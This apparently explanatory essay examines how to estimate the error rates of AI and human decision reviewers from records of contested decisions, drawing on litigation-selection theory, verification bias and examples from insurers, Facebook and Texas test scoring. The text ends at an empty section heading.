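# Evaluating AI judges when only contested decisions are checked

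## Background: what contested decisions reveal about errors

An AI reviewer is a system that makes a judgement a person would otherwise make, such as whether an insurer pays for a treatment, whether a post stays online, or how many points an essay earns. Anyone who runs such a system, or has to choose between it and a human reviewer, wants to know how often it is wrong. Checking every decision costs too much, so people use existing records of decisions that somebody challenged and somebody else then reviewed. These decisions are an unusual sample because the people affected chose which ones to challenge, for their own reasons.

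Health insurers increasingly rely on AI to process claims, PBS has reported. The health-policy organisation KFF found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims were appealed, counting denials by both people and machines. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated systems made about 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary users' content in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and users submitted 2.25 million complaints about removals. The Dallas Morning News reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) that computers score roughly three-quarters of the written answers in Texas's state school tests, and that by late July 2025 districts and parents had asked for a human rescore of about 21,600 of more than 3 million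 reading tests.

Neither Meta nor Texas relies on challenges alone. Meta audits random samples of decisions, and The Texas Tribune reports that people in Texas review at least a quarter of the scores. But appeals produce simple counts, and public arguments tend to rely on them.

### Two figures from one record

To contest a decision is to challenge it so that someone else checks it, whether by an appeal, a complaint or a request for review. A reversal is a contested decision that the checking body changes. Three quantities lie behind any such record:

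- e, the error rate: the share of all the reviewer's decisions that are wrong, contested or not
- a1: the chance that someone contests a wrong decision
- a0: the chance that someone contests a right one

Suppose for now that the checking body never errs, so that it reverses every wrong decision it sees and no right ones. (Real checking bodies do err.) Out of N decisions, e × N are wrong, and people contest a fraction a1 of them. The other (1 − e) × N are right, and people contest a fraction a0 of those. Dividing the reversals by all N decisions gives the first figure that organisations report:

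reversals per decision = e × a1

Since a1 is a probability, this product is at most e. Reversals per decision therefore understate the error rate unless people contest every mistake.

The second figure is the overturn rate, which is reversals divided by contested decisions:

overturn rate = (e × a1) / (e × a1 + (1 − e) × a0)

This is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of wrong decisions for each right one. Among contested decisions there are e × a1 wrong ones for every (1 − e) × a0 right ones, so

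odds of being overturned = e / (1 − e) × a1 / a0

The last factor, a1/a0, is the selectivity ratio, which is how many times more likely a wrong decision is to be contested than a right one. When the ratio is 1, the contested decisions are a fair sample, so the overturn rate equals the error rate. The overturn rate overstates the error rate when the ratio is above 1 and understates it when the ratio is below 1.

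Usually the ratio should be above 1, because people have some idea of whether a decision wronged them. A little direct evidence supports this. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) reports a field experiment on Reddit in which banned users had to complete extra steps to appeal. Users whose appeals a model rated more likely to succeed were also more likely to complete the steps. Similarly, a Texas official wrote that districts typically submit tests for rescoring only when the score has a reasonable chance of changing.

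The two figures can differ widely. Facebook restored 786,034 items after complaints about removals in that half-year, which is 35% of the complaints but 3.3% of the removals. The complaints and removals don't match exactly, since some complaints concerned earlier removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of wrong removals on Facebook at about 9%, between the two, but that figure is worldwide and from a year later.

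Published figures are not always named for the rate they measure. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but its denominator is everything the automated systems acted on, so it measures reversals per decision. Meta calls it only a "directionally approximate" indicator and concedes that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The blogger Maynard took the share of decided complaints that large platforms reversed, 39.1% in the second half of 2025, as the nearest thing to "a self-graded error rate". That share is an overturn rate, and the formula gives no reason to expect it to be close to e.

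Each side in Texas cited the figure that supported its case. The Dallas superintendent saw a pattern in the 35% of her district's 5,420 submitted tests that came back with higher scores. The state agency replied that such tests were a small fraction of all those taken, and statewide, changed scores make up about 0.2% of reading tests. Both calculations are correct, but the share of tests with a wrong score could be far from either figure.

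Comparing overturn rates across organisations is no more reliable. The AI company Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, an overturn rate of about 3.3%, a tenth of Facebook's. These counts are consistent with the bans being far more accurate than Facebook's removals, but also with rightly banned users appealing about as readily as wrongly banned ones, which would lower the selectivity ratio towards 1.

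### A worse reviewer with better figures

In a hypothetical example, a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each make 10,000 decisions. The AI is wrong more often, but people contest its mistakes half as often as the human's.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 12% |
| Chance that someone contests a wrong decision (a1) | 30% | 15% |
| Chance that someone contests a right decision (a0) | 2% | 2% |
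| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions contested, all reversed | 300 | 180 |
| Right decisions contested, all upheld | 180 | 176 |
| Total contested | 480 | 356 |
| Overturn rate | 62.5% | 50.6% |
| Reversals per decision | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The AI makes 200 more mistakes than the human but looks better on both reported figures. The two figures share a numerator, which a low a1 shrinks, so their agreement does not confirm that the AI is better. The selectivity ratio is 15 for the human and 7.5 for the AI, and this difference is large enough to make the AI look better despite its higher error rate.

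An evaluator cannot determine a reviewer's error rate from the record alone. For each reviewer, the evaluator sees how many decisions people contested and how many of those the checking body reversed. These two numbers are not enough to determine three unknowns, which are the error rate, the share of wrong decisions that people contest, and the share of right decisions that they contest. The AI's record of 356 contests and 180 reversals fits an error rate of 12%, but it fits 4% equally well if people contest 45% of the wrong decisions and about 1.8% of the right ones.

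### What the record proves on its own

Suppose the evaluator assumes nothing about the uncontested decisions. Of the human's 10,000 decisions, 300 are known to be wrong, 180 are known to be right, and 9,520 are unchecked. The error rate is 3.0% if all the unchecked decisions are right and 98.2% if they are all wrong. The same calculation for the AI gives a range from 1.8% to 98.2%. The width of each range is the share of decisions that nobody checked, so more decisions will not narrow it unless people also contest a larger share of them.

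The 98.2% figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires knowledge from outside the record. Under the modest assumption that wrong decisions are at least as likely to be contested as right ones, the error rate can be no higher than the overturn rate. The ranges then shrink to 3.0–62.5% for the human and 1.8–50.6% for the AI. They overlap almost entirely, so we still can't tell which reviewer is better.

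*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, distinguishes between using appeals to estimate errors and using them to set a minimum. An estimate requires the people who appeal to resemble those who don't. The minimum is useful because it holds even if they differ, though it will be low if few people appeal. In the paper's illustration, a platform removes a million items under a declared limit of 3% wrong removals, or 30,000, and then reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. The platform has exceeded its limit, whoever appealed. The argument requires every reversal to belong to one of the million removals and most reversals to correct real mistakes, though in this case more than a third could be spurious before the conclusion failed.

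This kind of test can show that a reviewer has exceeded an error limit, but not that a reviewer has stayed within it. If the limit for both reviewers in the example is 2.5%, the human's reversals, at 3.0% of all decisions, prove a breach. The AI's reversals, at 1.8%, do not, although its true error rate is nearly five times the limit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want a result that shows no breach to be reported as "no contradiction detected", not as evidence that the decisions were sound. They also point out that an organisation can keep the test from detecting a breach by granting fewer appeals.

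Evaluators can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without making assumptions about the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a method that allows for every possible pattern in those outcomes and can, in some cases, construct an algorithm that beats the existing one under all of them. The example does not allow a firm conclusion, because either reviewer could be the better one.

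### Mistakes that nobody has a reason to contest

So far a1 has been a single number, but there are two kinds of mistake, with very different chances of being challenged. A claimant has a reason to appeal when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim but not when it wrongly pays one, and the people who bear the cost of that payment may never hear of it. Rules can also limit corrections to one direction. In Texas, a rescore can raise a student's points but never lower them, so it cannot correct a grade that was too generous.

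Facebook is a partial exception because people who report a post can complain if Meta leaves it up. They made 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary content in the first half of 2025, which led to about 190,000 removals. These complaints still cover only posts that someone saw, objected to and reported.

Two further measures keep the two kinds of mistake apart. Call a case positive if it ought to be refused (or removed, or flagged) and negative if it ought to be left alone. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are positive, and that the mistakes in the running example fall like this:

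| | Ought to be refused | Ought to be approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer refuses | True positives: human 1,500, AI 1,100 | False positives: human 500, AI 300 |
| Reviewer approves | False negatives: human 500, AI 900 | True negatives: human 7,500, AI 7,700 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positive cases that the reviewer catches. In the first column, the human catches 1,500 of 2,000, or 75%, and the AI catches 55%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the reviewer leaves alone. In the second column, it is about 94% for the human and 96% for the AI.

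Now suppose people contest 60% of wrongful refusals, whoever made them, and never contest an approval. The human gets 300 reversals and the AI gets 180, exactly as before. Leniency alone can therefore produce the AI's low a1, even if people treat human and machine decisions alike, because it shifts the AI's errors from refusals to approvals, which nobody contests. The appeal figures correctly show that the AI wrongly refuses fewer people, but they omit the 900 bad cases it approves.

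The same gap arises under European law. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't specify what to measure it against. In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that accuracy should be interpreted as both precision, the share of removals that are correct, and recall, the share of violating content that is removed. Complaints about removals provide evidence about precision, but recall also depends on what the platform left up, and the naive way to estimate it requires labelling a huge amount of that material by hand.

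When a judge decides on bail, the court later learns whether a released defendant turns up, but not whether a detained defendant would have. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) use this case in *The Selective Labels Problem* to explain that it is hard to test whether an algorithm would decide better than the judges, because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

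Medical researchers have measured how large the effect can get. In medicine, the reference standard is the procedure whose result is treated as the truth, and verification bias is the distortion that arises when the choice of which cases to check depends on the decision or on the truth. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer. Often only patients who test positive are given a colonoscopy, the reference standard, so the count leaves out most of the cancers the test missed and most of the healthy people it correctly cleared. In a meta-analysis, the test's sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 88% in studies with this bias, compared with 36% and 96% in studies without it.

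## Working out who contests a decision and why

In the stool-test studies, doctors chose which patients to check, whereas in an appeals record the people affected by decisions choose which ones to contest. An evaluation therefore has to begin with an account of how they choose. The selectivity ratio measures the result of their choices but doesn't explain it, so evaluators can't use it to predict when the result will change, for example because the organisation raises a fee or replaces a human reviewer with an AI.

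The most developed account comes from the study of lawsuits. A plaintiff (the person who sues) and a defendant can let a court decide, or they can settle, meaning the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim. Court judgments therefore cover only the disputes that the parties failed to settle. Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1980s about what kind of sample this leaves.

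### Why close cases go to trial

The best-known model comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set it out in steps:

1. Each dispute is a point y on a line. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the dispute lies.
2. The law sets a standard, y*. The plaintiff wins every case at or to the right of y* and loses every case to the left of it.
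3. Neither party knows exactly where the case lies. Each estimates y with a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. From that estimate each party works out the chance that the plaintiff will win. Call the plaintiff's figure Pp and the defendant's Pd.
4. Each party compares a trial with a settlement.

Let J be the damages at stake, Cp and Cd the two parties' trial costs, and Sp and Sd their costs of settling. The plaintiff will accept no less than Pp × J − Cp + Sp, and the defendant will pay no more than Pd × J + Cd − Sd. If the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum, no settlement suits both, and they go to trial. With C and S for the combined costs, that condition becomes

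Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

A case should go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than the costs a settlement would save, as a share of the stakes. Priest and Klein also assumed that the parties always settle when some sum would suit both, which is less obvious, since bargaining can break down.

The same disagreement about the facts matters much more when a case is near the standard than when it is far from it. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, the defendant's estimate lies one standard deviation to the left of the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is on the standard, the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the standard, the figures are 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about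 2 points.

Suppose the damages are $100,000, and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement, so the threshold is 20 points. In the close case, the plaintiff wants at least $40,000 and the defendant will pay at most $26,000, so they go to trial. In a clear case on the other side of the standard, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 99.9% and the defendant puts it at 97.8%. The plaintiff wants at least $89,900 and the defendant will pay up to $107,800, so they settle. The court's record therefore tends to leave out the clearest wrongs as well as the weakest claims.

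This also explains the model's famous 50% win rate for plaintiffs. As σ shrinks, the parties disagree enough to go to trial only when a case lies in a narrow band around the standard. A very narrow band contains about as many cases to the right of the standard as to the left, whatever the pattern further out, so plaintiffs win about half of the trials.

Applied to contested decisions, this model treats the person who contests a decision as the plaintiff and the reviewer's wrong decisions as the cases to the right of the standard. If contests followed this model closely, a reviewer who was wrong 5% of the time and one wrong 40% of the time would both have an overturn rate of about 50%.

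### Which predictions hold

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) separates six claims that readers had conflated and works out which follow from the model. In the table, "win rate" means the share of trials that plaintiffs win, and "in the limit" means as both parties' errors shrink towards zero.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Does it hold? |
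|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Yes, and in nearly all rival models too |
| Fifty-percent limit | In the limit, the win rate approaches 50% | Yes, if the stakes are equal |
| Irrelevance of the dispute distribution | In the limit, the mix of strong and weak cases does not affect the win rate | Yes |
| Asymmetric stakes | In the limit, the side with more at stake wins more than half | Yes |
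| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | Yes if the parties predict very accurately, otherwise only for some mixes of cases |
| No inferences | The win rate reveals nothing about the law or the judges | No, under plausible assumptions |

The proofs are fairly general, requiring only that the distribution of disputes be continuous, bounded and nowhere zero. The asymmetric-stakes result holds because a defendant with more to lose, such as a doctor worried about reputation, will settle even close cases and go to trial only in the safest ones.

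Three of the results, however, describe the limit in which parties predict outcomes almost perfectly, and real courts seem to be a long way from it. Priest and Klein thought courts were close to it because only about 1% of American cases reached trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. Later researchers found that judges end many cases by ruling on written motions. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. Parties near the limit would settle far more often than that. Away from the limit, selection is only partial, which is why the no-inferences claim fails even within Priest and Klein's own model.

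For an evaluator, the irrelevance hypothesis matters most because the mix of strong and weak cases corresponds to the error rate. The hypothesis holds only in the limit, so a real overturn rate can still carry some information about errors. How much depends on how accurately people judge their own cases, which an evaluator can't learn from the record of contests.

### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both parties are equally well informed. Bebchuk (1984) and others, whose work Klerman and Lee review, assumed that only one side knows how strong the case is. In the simplest version, called a screening model, the uninformed side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

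For example, suppose half of all defendants have an 80% chance of losing at trial and the other half have a 20% chance. Each defendant knows which group they are in, but the plaintiff does not. The damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling adds no costs. Including damages, a defendant in the first group expects a trial to cost $90,000, and one in the second group expects $30,000. If the plaintiff demands $30,000, every defendant settles. If the plaintiff demands $90,000, the first group settles and the second goes to trial, where the plaintiff gains $10,000 on average after costs. The higher demand brings in $50,000 on average, so the plaintiff chooses it. Plaintiffs then win 20% of trials, although they would win 50% if every case were tried.

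If the two groups' chances of losing are instead 90% and 60%, the plaintiff does best by demanding $100,000, the 60% group goes to trial, and plaintiffs win 60% of trials. Shavell (1996) proved in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* that plaintiffs can win any share of trials, and that whatever the share, the settled cases could have had any other win rate if tried. Hylton (1993) had shown that the better-informed side generally wins more often at trial, because it settles the cases it expects to lose. Neither result gives a reason to expect a win rate of 50%.

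In Priest and Klein's model, the close cases go to trial, while in a screening model the cases at one extreme do. When both sides have some private information, the results look more like Priest and Klein's. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that close cases are still more likely to go to trial, and that the 50% limit still holds under some common ways of modelling the bargaining.

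### Appeals as a filter for errors

Unlike a lawsuit, an appeal against a court's ruling doesn't depend on the parties first failing to agree on a settlement. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals exist to use what losing parties know. Losing parties often have some idea whether the court made a mistake, so letting them decide when to appeal directs the higher court to the likely errors. It also saves money, because the higher court hears only some of the cases.

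Shavell gave the condition for this to work in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996). Let c be the cost of an appeal, Rc the expected return from appealing when the court made an error, and Rn the expected return when it did not. If

Rc > c > Rn

then people appeal when there was an error and only then. If c is below Rn, every disappointed party appeals, and a fee can restore the condition. If c is above Rc, nobody appeals, and a subsidy can restore it.

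When the filter works perfectly, every wrong decision is appealed (a1 = 1) and no correct decision is (a0 = 0). The overturn rate is then 100% however good the reviewer is, and reversals per decision equal the error rate. If everyone appeals, the overturn rate equals the error rate. A change in the fee could therefore move the overturn rate between the error rate and 100% even if the quality of the decisions stayed the same.

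The accounts so far imply very different overturn rates for the same reviewer. The table shows these rates for a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, assuming, as before, that the checking body never makes mistakes.

| Who contests | What reaches the checking body | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides predict well, have equal stakes and can settle | Close cases | About 50% |
| One side knows more, and they can settle | Mostly cases that favour the informed side | Could be anything |
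| Everyone with a wrong decision, and nobody else | Every wrong decision | 100% |
| Everyone | Every decision | 10% |

The running example involves no settlement, so Priest and Klein's prediction does not apply to it. The prediction therefore gives no reason to read the AI's 50.6% overturn rate in that example as a sign of well-informed challengers and close cases.

Real appeals are far from perfect at picking out wrong decisions. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. If the higher courts were always right, the odds that an appealed decision was wrong would be 1 to 3. Suppose the lower courts were wrong in 10% of all cases, which is odds of 1 to 9. The selectivity ratio would then be only 3, well below the 15 and 7.5 in the running example. So many appeals may fail partly because people who appeal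 do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they bring some appeals that are not worth the total expense.

The filter also depends on how the checking body treats a contest. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, warns that courts should not treat an appeal itself as evidence of a mistake. If they did, people with correct rulings would also gain by appealing, and appeals would no longer separate them from people with wrong rulings. Appeal courts avoid this by considering only the trial record. An organisation that checks contested decisions could similarly have its staff judge each case on the original material.

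### What researchers found when they tested the theories

Settled cases have no verdict, which makes it hard to test any of this or to evaluate a reviewer. The most informative studies found another way to learn what the verdict would have been.

In what Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, Studdert and Mello (2007) had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones, and judge whether each claim involved a medical error. Only 10% of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. If we treat going to trial as contesting a decision, the selectivity ratio is about 0.43, whereas one would expect a ratio above 1 for appeals. With a ratio below 1, the overturn rate would no longer be a ceiling on the error rate. For example, if 40% of all claims involved an error, only about 22% of the tried claims would at these trial rates.

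Medieval English court records show a bias in the same direction. In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime could prosecute privately and settle with the accused. From 1239, royal judges often sent the accused to a jury even after a settlement. They could do this because jurors were local men who already knew about the dispute, or were supposed to, and did not need the prosecutor's evidence. Klerman compared verdicts from 1239 to 1263 in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*. Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 82% of 60 settled cases but only 37% of 123 litigated ones. (Klerman and Lee's review prints these two percentages the wrong way round.) The rate for both groups together was about 52%, so an estimate based only on litigated cases would have been too low.

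Klerman's data also include 57 cases that the prosecutor dropped without a settlement, and in 74% of these the jury said the accused was innocent. The uncontested cases were therefore a mixture of unusually strong and unusually weak ones. An evaluator who assumes that uncontested decisions are all alike could make a serious mistake.

The medieval figures warrant caution because more than half of the known settled cases have no recorded verdict, and jurors may have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman concludes that the difference remains large under the most plausible assumptions about the missing verdicts. However, the figures do not show which theory is right. The accused had more at stake, because fines went to the king and not to the prosecutor, and they presumably also knew more about their own guilt. Either fact could explain why the accused did better in the cases they fought.

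Other researchers looked for the drift towards 50%. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates and win rates across types of case and across judges. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where few cases, around 10%, went to trial, but their win rates were often far from half where more did. This fits Priest and Klein's model, in which a low trial rate is a sign that the parties predict well. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, tested the model on about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than 25% of cases settle. They also found support for the 50% prediction, and less for models in which only one side is informed, but they call the findings suggestive and not conclusive. Most studies that only test whether plaintiffs win half of all trials find that they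 do not. This is weak evidence against the model, because it predicts 50% only when the parties have equal stakes and predict very accurately.

The evidence on unequal stakes is thinner. In another study that Klerman and Lee review, Kessler and colleagues (1996) found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

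One data set seems to show almost no selection. New York lawyers who work for a share of the winnings must file a statement when a case closes, even if it settled. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found that 84% of the cases in state courts from 2004 to 2013 settled, and that settled and litigated cases brought in almost exactly the same amount on average. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) reported that the distributions of the amounts were also very similar. It offers a model without selection that fits the data, but shows that generalised versions of the older models can fit it too. The comparison covers only money, and no expert judged which claims were valid, so the New York data cannot rule out the kind of selection that Studdert and Mello found.

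The most encouraging result for an evaluator comes from employment discrimination suits. Siegelman and Donohue (1995) reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones and so bring weaker cases. If one could infer nothing about the quality of cases from win rates, the rates would stay the same in a recession, but they fell. Klerman and Lee know of no other direct test of the no-inferences claim, but they consider this one high quality. The result suggests that an overturn rate can change with the share of decisions that are wrong, even though it does not measure that share.

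### Contesting a decision without a settlement

In many appeals against a reviewer there is nobody to bargain with. A user whose post has disappeared can fill in a form or leave it. Only the challenger's own calculation matters, and in its simplest form it is

contest if q × V > c

where q is the chance of a reversal as the challenger sees it, V is what a reversal would be worth to them, and c is the cost of contesting, including time and trouble.

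In Priest and Klein's model, the clearest wrongs drop out of the contested cases because the defendant pays to settle them. When nobody can settle, people are most likely to contest these decisions, since q is highest for them. Suppose that challengers become very good at judging their own cases, and that a reversal is always worth more than the cost of contesting. They then contest all the wrong decisions and no right ones, so the overturn rate approaches 100%, as with Shavell's perfect filter. The same improvement in information leads to 50% in Priest and Klein's model, but that rate has no special meaning when nobody can settle.

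The rule can also produce the figures in the running example. Suppose contesting a decision takes $60 worth of effort. People who got a wrong decision from the human reviewer think they have a 60% chance of a reversal, and people who got a right one think they have a 10% chance. The first group will contest if more than $100 is at stake, and the second if more than $600 is. If 30% of decisions involve more than $100 and 2% involve more than $600, then a1 is 30% and a0 is 2%.

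Now suppose that the AI's notices explain less, and people it has wronged put their chance of winning at 40%. They will contest only if more than $150 is at stake. If 15% of decisions involve that much, a1 is 15%, which is the AI's figure. Whether people really do react differently to an AI is an empirical question, but vaguer notices could be enough to produce a difference of this size, without any hostility or deference towards machines.

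A change in the cost of contesting can have as large an effect. Suppose the organisation adds a second form, which doubles that cost to $120. People now contest wrong decisions only when more than $200 is at stake, and right ones only when more than $1,200 is. If 9% of decisions exceed $200 and 0.5% exceed $1,200, people contest 90 of the human's 1,000 wrong decisions and 45 of the 9,000 right ones. Reversals per decision fall from 3.0% to 0.9%, which might look like a great improvement, and the overturn rate rises from 62.5% to 66.7%, but the human is still wrong 10% of the time.

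The settlement models become relevant again when an organisation can concede a case before a formal review, for instance when a customer phones to complain and a clerk corrects the decision. The organisation may know better than the customer which decisions it could not defend. If it concedes those, the formal record will contain too few clear errors, and the selectivity ratio could fall below 1, as in the malpractice claims. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by counting the informal complaints as contests and the corrections as possible reversals.

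### When overturn rates still allow a comparison

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two reviewers is better may not need the error rate itself. Klerman and Lee (2014) argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that trial win rates can support such comparisons because selection is partial. They found that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, plaintiffs win more trials when the law becomes sufficiently more favourable to them, and that the effect is large enough to detect in samples of reasonable size. The same reasoning applies to differences between decision-makers. In the model, moving the standard to the left is equivalent to moving every case to the right, so the result should also hold when one reviewer's decisions are all somewhat closer to being wrong, or further past that point, than another's.

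Comparing win rates between two sets of cases is informative only if the cases are similar apart from the difference of interest. The stakes must also be similar, because a change in damages can raise or lower the win rate. The difference must be large enough, and selection must not be too strong. Lee and Klerman note that a change in the plaintiffs' favour can even lower their win rate when both parties predict very accurately and take the mix of cases into account.

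Gelbach (2016) calls Klerman and Lee's case for using such data "unduly optimistic". In *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, Lahav and Siegelman (2019) studied a ten-year decline in plaintiffs' win rate in American federal courts. They attributed perhaps 60% of the decline to a change in the types of case filed, but could not explain the rest. They also point out that the win rate can rise even as the standard moves against plaintiffs. At the least, an evaluator should compare reviewers within the same type of case, and preferably on cases assigned to them at random.

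For appeals without settlement, the odds formula from the previous section implies that overturn rates rank two reviewers correctly if their selectivity ratios are the same, because the formula then multiplies both reviewers' error odds by the same number. The ranking can still be correct if the ratios differ slightly. In the example, the AI's error odds are 12 to 88 and the human's are 10 to 90, so the AI's are about 1.23 times as high. The overturn rates would rank the two correctly if the human's selectivity ratio were less than 1.23 times the AI's, but it is twice the AI's, which reverses the ranking. Random assignment would not fix this, because people see who decided their case and what the letter said before they choose whether to contest.

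Whether two selectivity ratios are likely to be close depends on who the challengers are. An evaluator should record four things about them, and the same four about people who did not contest, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the challengers with:

- **Stakes.** Record what a reversal would be worth to the person. In a study of American tax cases that Klerman and Lee cite, Lederman (1999) found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial.
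- **Cost.** Record the fee, the number of steps, the deadline, and any help the person had. In more than 200,000 federal lawsuits, Eisenberg and Farber (1997), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, found that cases brought by individuals went to trial more often than other cases but succeeded less often. They expected this because individuals vary more than companies in how costly they find litigation, and those who find it cheap are the likeliest to sue.
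- **Information.** Record what the notice said about the reasons for the decision, and whether the person could see the rule and the evidence. These affect how well people can tell a wrong decision from a right one.
- **Repeat use.** Record how often the same person or firm has contested decisions before, and with what result. Chang and Hubbard found that companies won more often than individuals in Taiwan, which fits the idea that experience helps. A few frequent challengers can also account for much of a record, in which case the overturn rate may describe their habits more than the reviewer's mistakes.

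## Checking what a reversal proves

Checking bodies reverse some decisions that were right when the reviewer made them, and they reverse some without looking at the case. But every calculation so far has treated a reversal as proof that the reviewer made a mistake. The overturn rate, reversals per decision and the minimum that Agarwal and colleagues recommend all depend on this assumption.

A dispute about American nursing care shows how much this can matter. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the public scheme for older people. The US health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that 19 organisations running such plans refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and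 the organisations reversed 95% of those. Reversals therefore made up about 17% of all refusals, and if each one corrected a mistake, at least that share of refusals was wrong. Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, reports an objection from AHIP, the insurers' trade group, that reversals often happen because a provider's office sends information missing from the first request. If that explained half of the reversals, the minimum would fall below 9%.

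### New evidence

A reviewer can judge a file correctly and still be reversed on appeal because the appeal body has more evidence. Whether the original decision counts as an error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A test of how well an AI reads files should check its verdict against the evidence it had. But if the evaluation is meant to count people who went without money they were entitled to, a missing document is part of the failure, especially if the system never requested it.

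Britain's Department for Work and Pensions records why tribunals overturn its decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. *Personal Independence Payment* (Davies, 2024), a minister's answer to Parliament, gives the figures. In the first nine months of 2023, the recorded reason was new documents in 1% of overturned decisions, oral evidence in 37%, and a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 56%. In 2015, oral evidence accounted for 67% and a different conclusion for 13%. The department records one reason per appeal and advises caution with these unpublished data, but a change this large means a reversal in 2015 is a different kind of evidence about the original decision than a reversal in 2023.

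If the same 56% applied to the human reviewer in the running example, 168 of the human's 300 reversals would be disagreements about the same facts. Suppose the AI's online form collects every document at the start, so all 180 of its reversals are disagreements of this kind. The human would still have more reversals, but the AI would have more of the kind that suggests a misjudged file.

The department's response shows why an evaluator shouldn't simply discard the other reversals. The department gave its staff more time to contact claimants when further evidence might support a claim, which makes sense only if staff could have obtained some of the missing evidence.

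### When the checker applies a different test

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body in Ireland that rules on disputes between social media platforms and their users in the European Union. It began accepting cases in November 2024 under the Digital Services Act. Its rulings do not bind the platforms. The Centre assesses whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, which it interprets with reference to human rights.

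One Appeals Centre case concerned a Facebook post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should consult a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation and left the post up. The Appeals Centre overturned that decision, citing the policy rationale's stance against harmful stereotypes and Meta's general principles of "Voice, Dignity and Safety". A moderator who applied only the policy's detailed rules could have followed instructions correctly and still been overturned. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence about how to read the policy than it is evidence that the moderator was careless.

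Other checking bodies ask only whether the first decision was reasonable, so they uphold wrong decisions that were defensible. If such a body upheld 30% of the human reviewer's wrong decisions in the running example, it would reverse 210 of the 480 contested decisions instead of 300. The overturn rate would fall from 62.5% to about 44% with no change in the reviewer's work.

A checker can also defer to the first verdict after reading it and its reasons, even when no rule requires deference. In medicine, incorporation bias arises when the result under test forms part of the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* gives the example of a model that uses a molecular test as an input when researchers also use that test to help define which nodules are benign. The model then agrees with the reference standard partly because both use the same test. The same bias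 arises in an appeal if the file includes an AI's fraud score as evidence against the claimant.

A checker who sees the original verdict and reasons may uphold a bad decision because it is well explained, or overturn a good one because the explanation is curt. An AI that writes better explanations than a human might therefore have fewer decisions overturned than the human, even if their verdicts were the same. An organisation can measure the effect of seeing the verdict and reasons by hiding them from the checker in a random half of its appeals and comparing the overturn rates.

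### Reversals without a review

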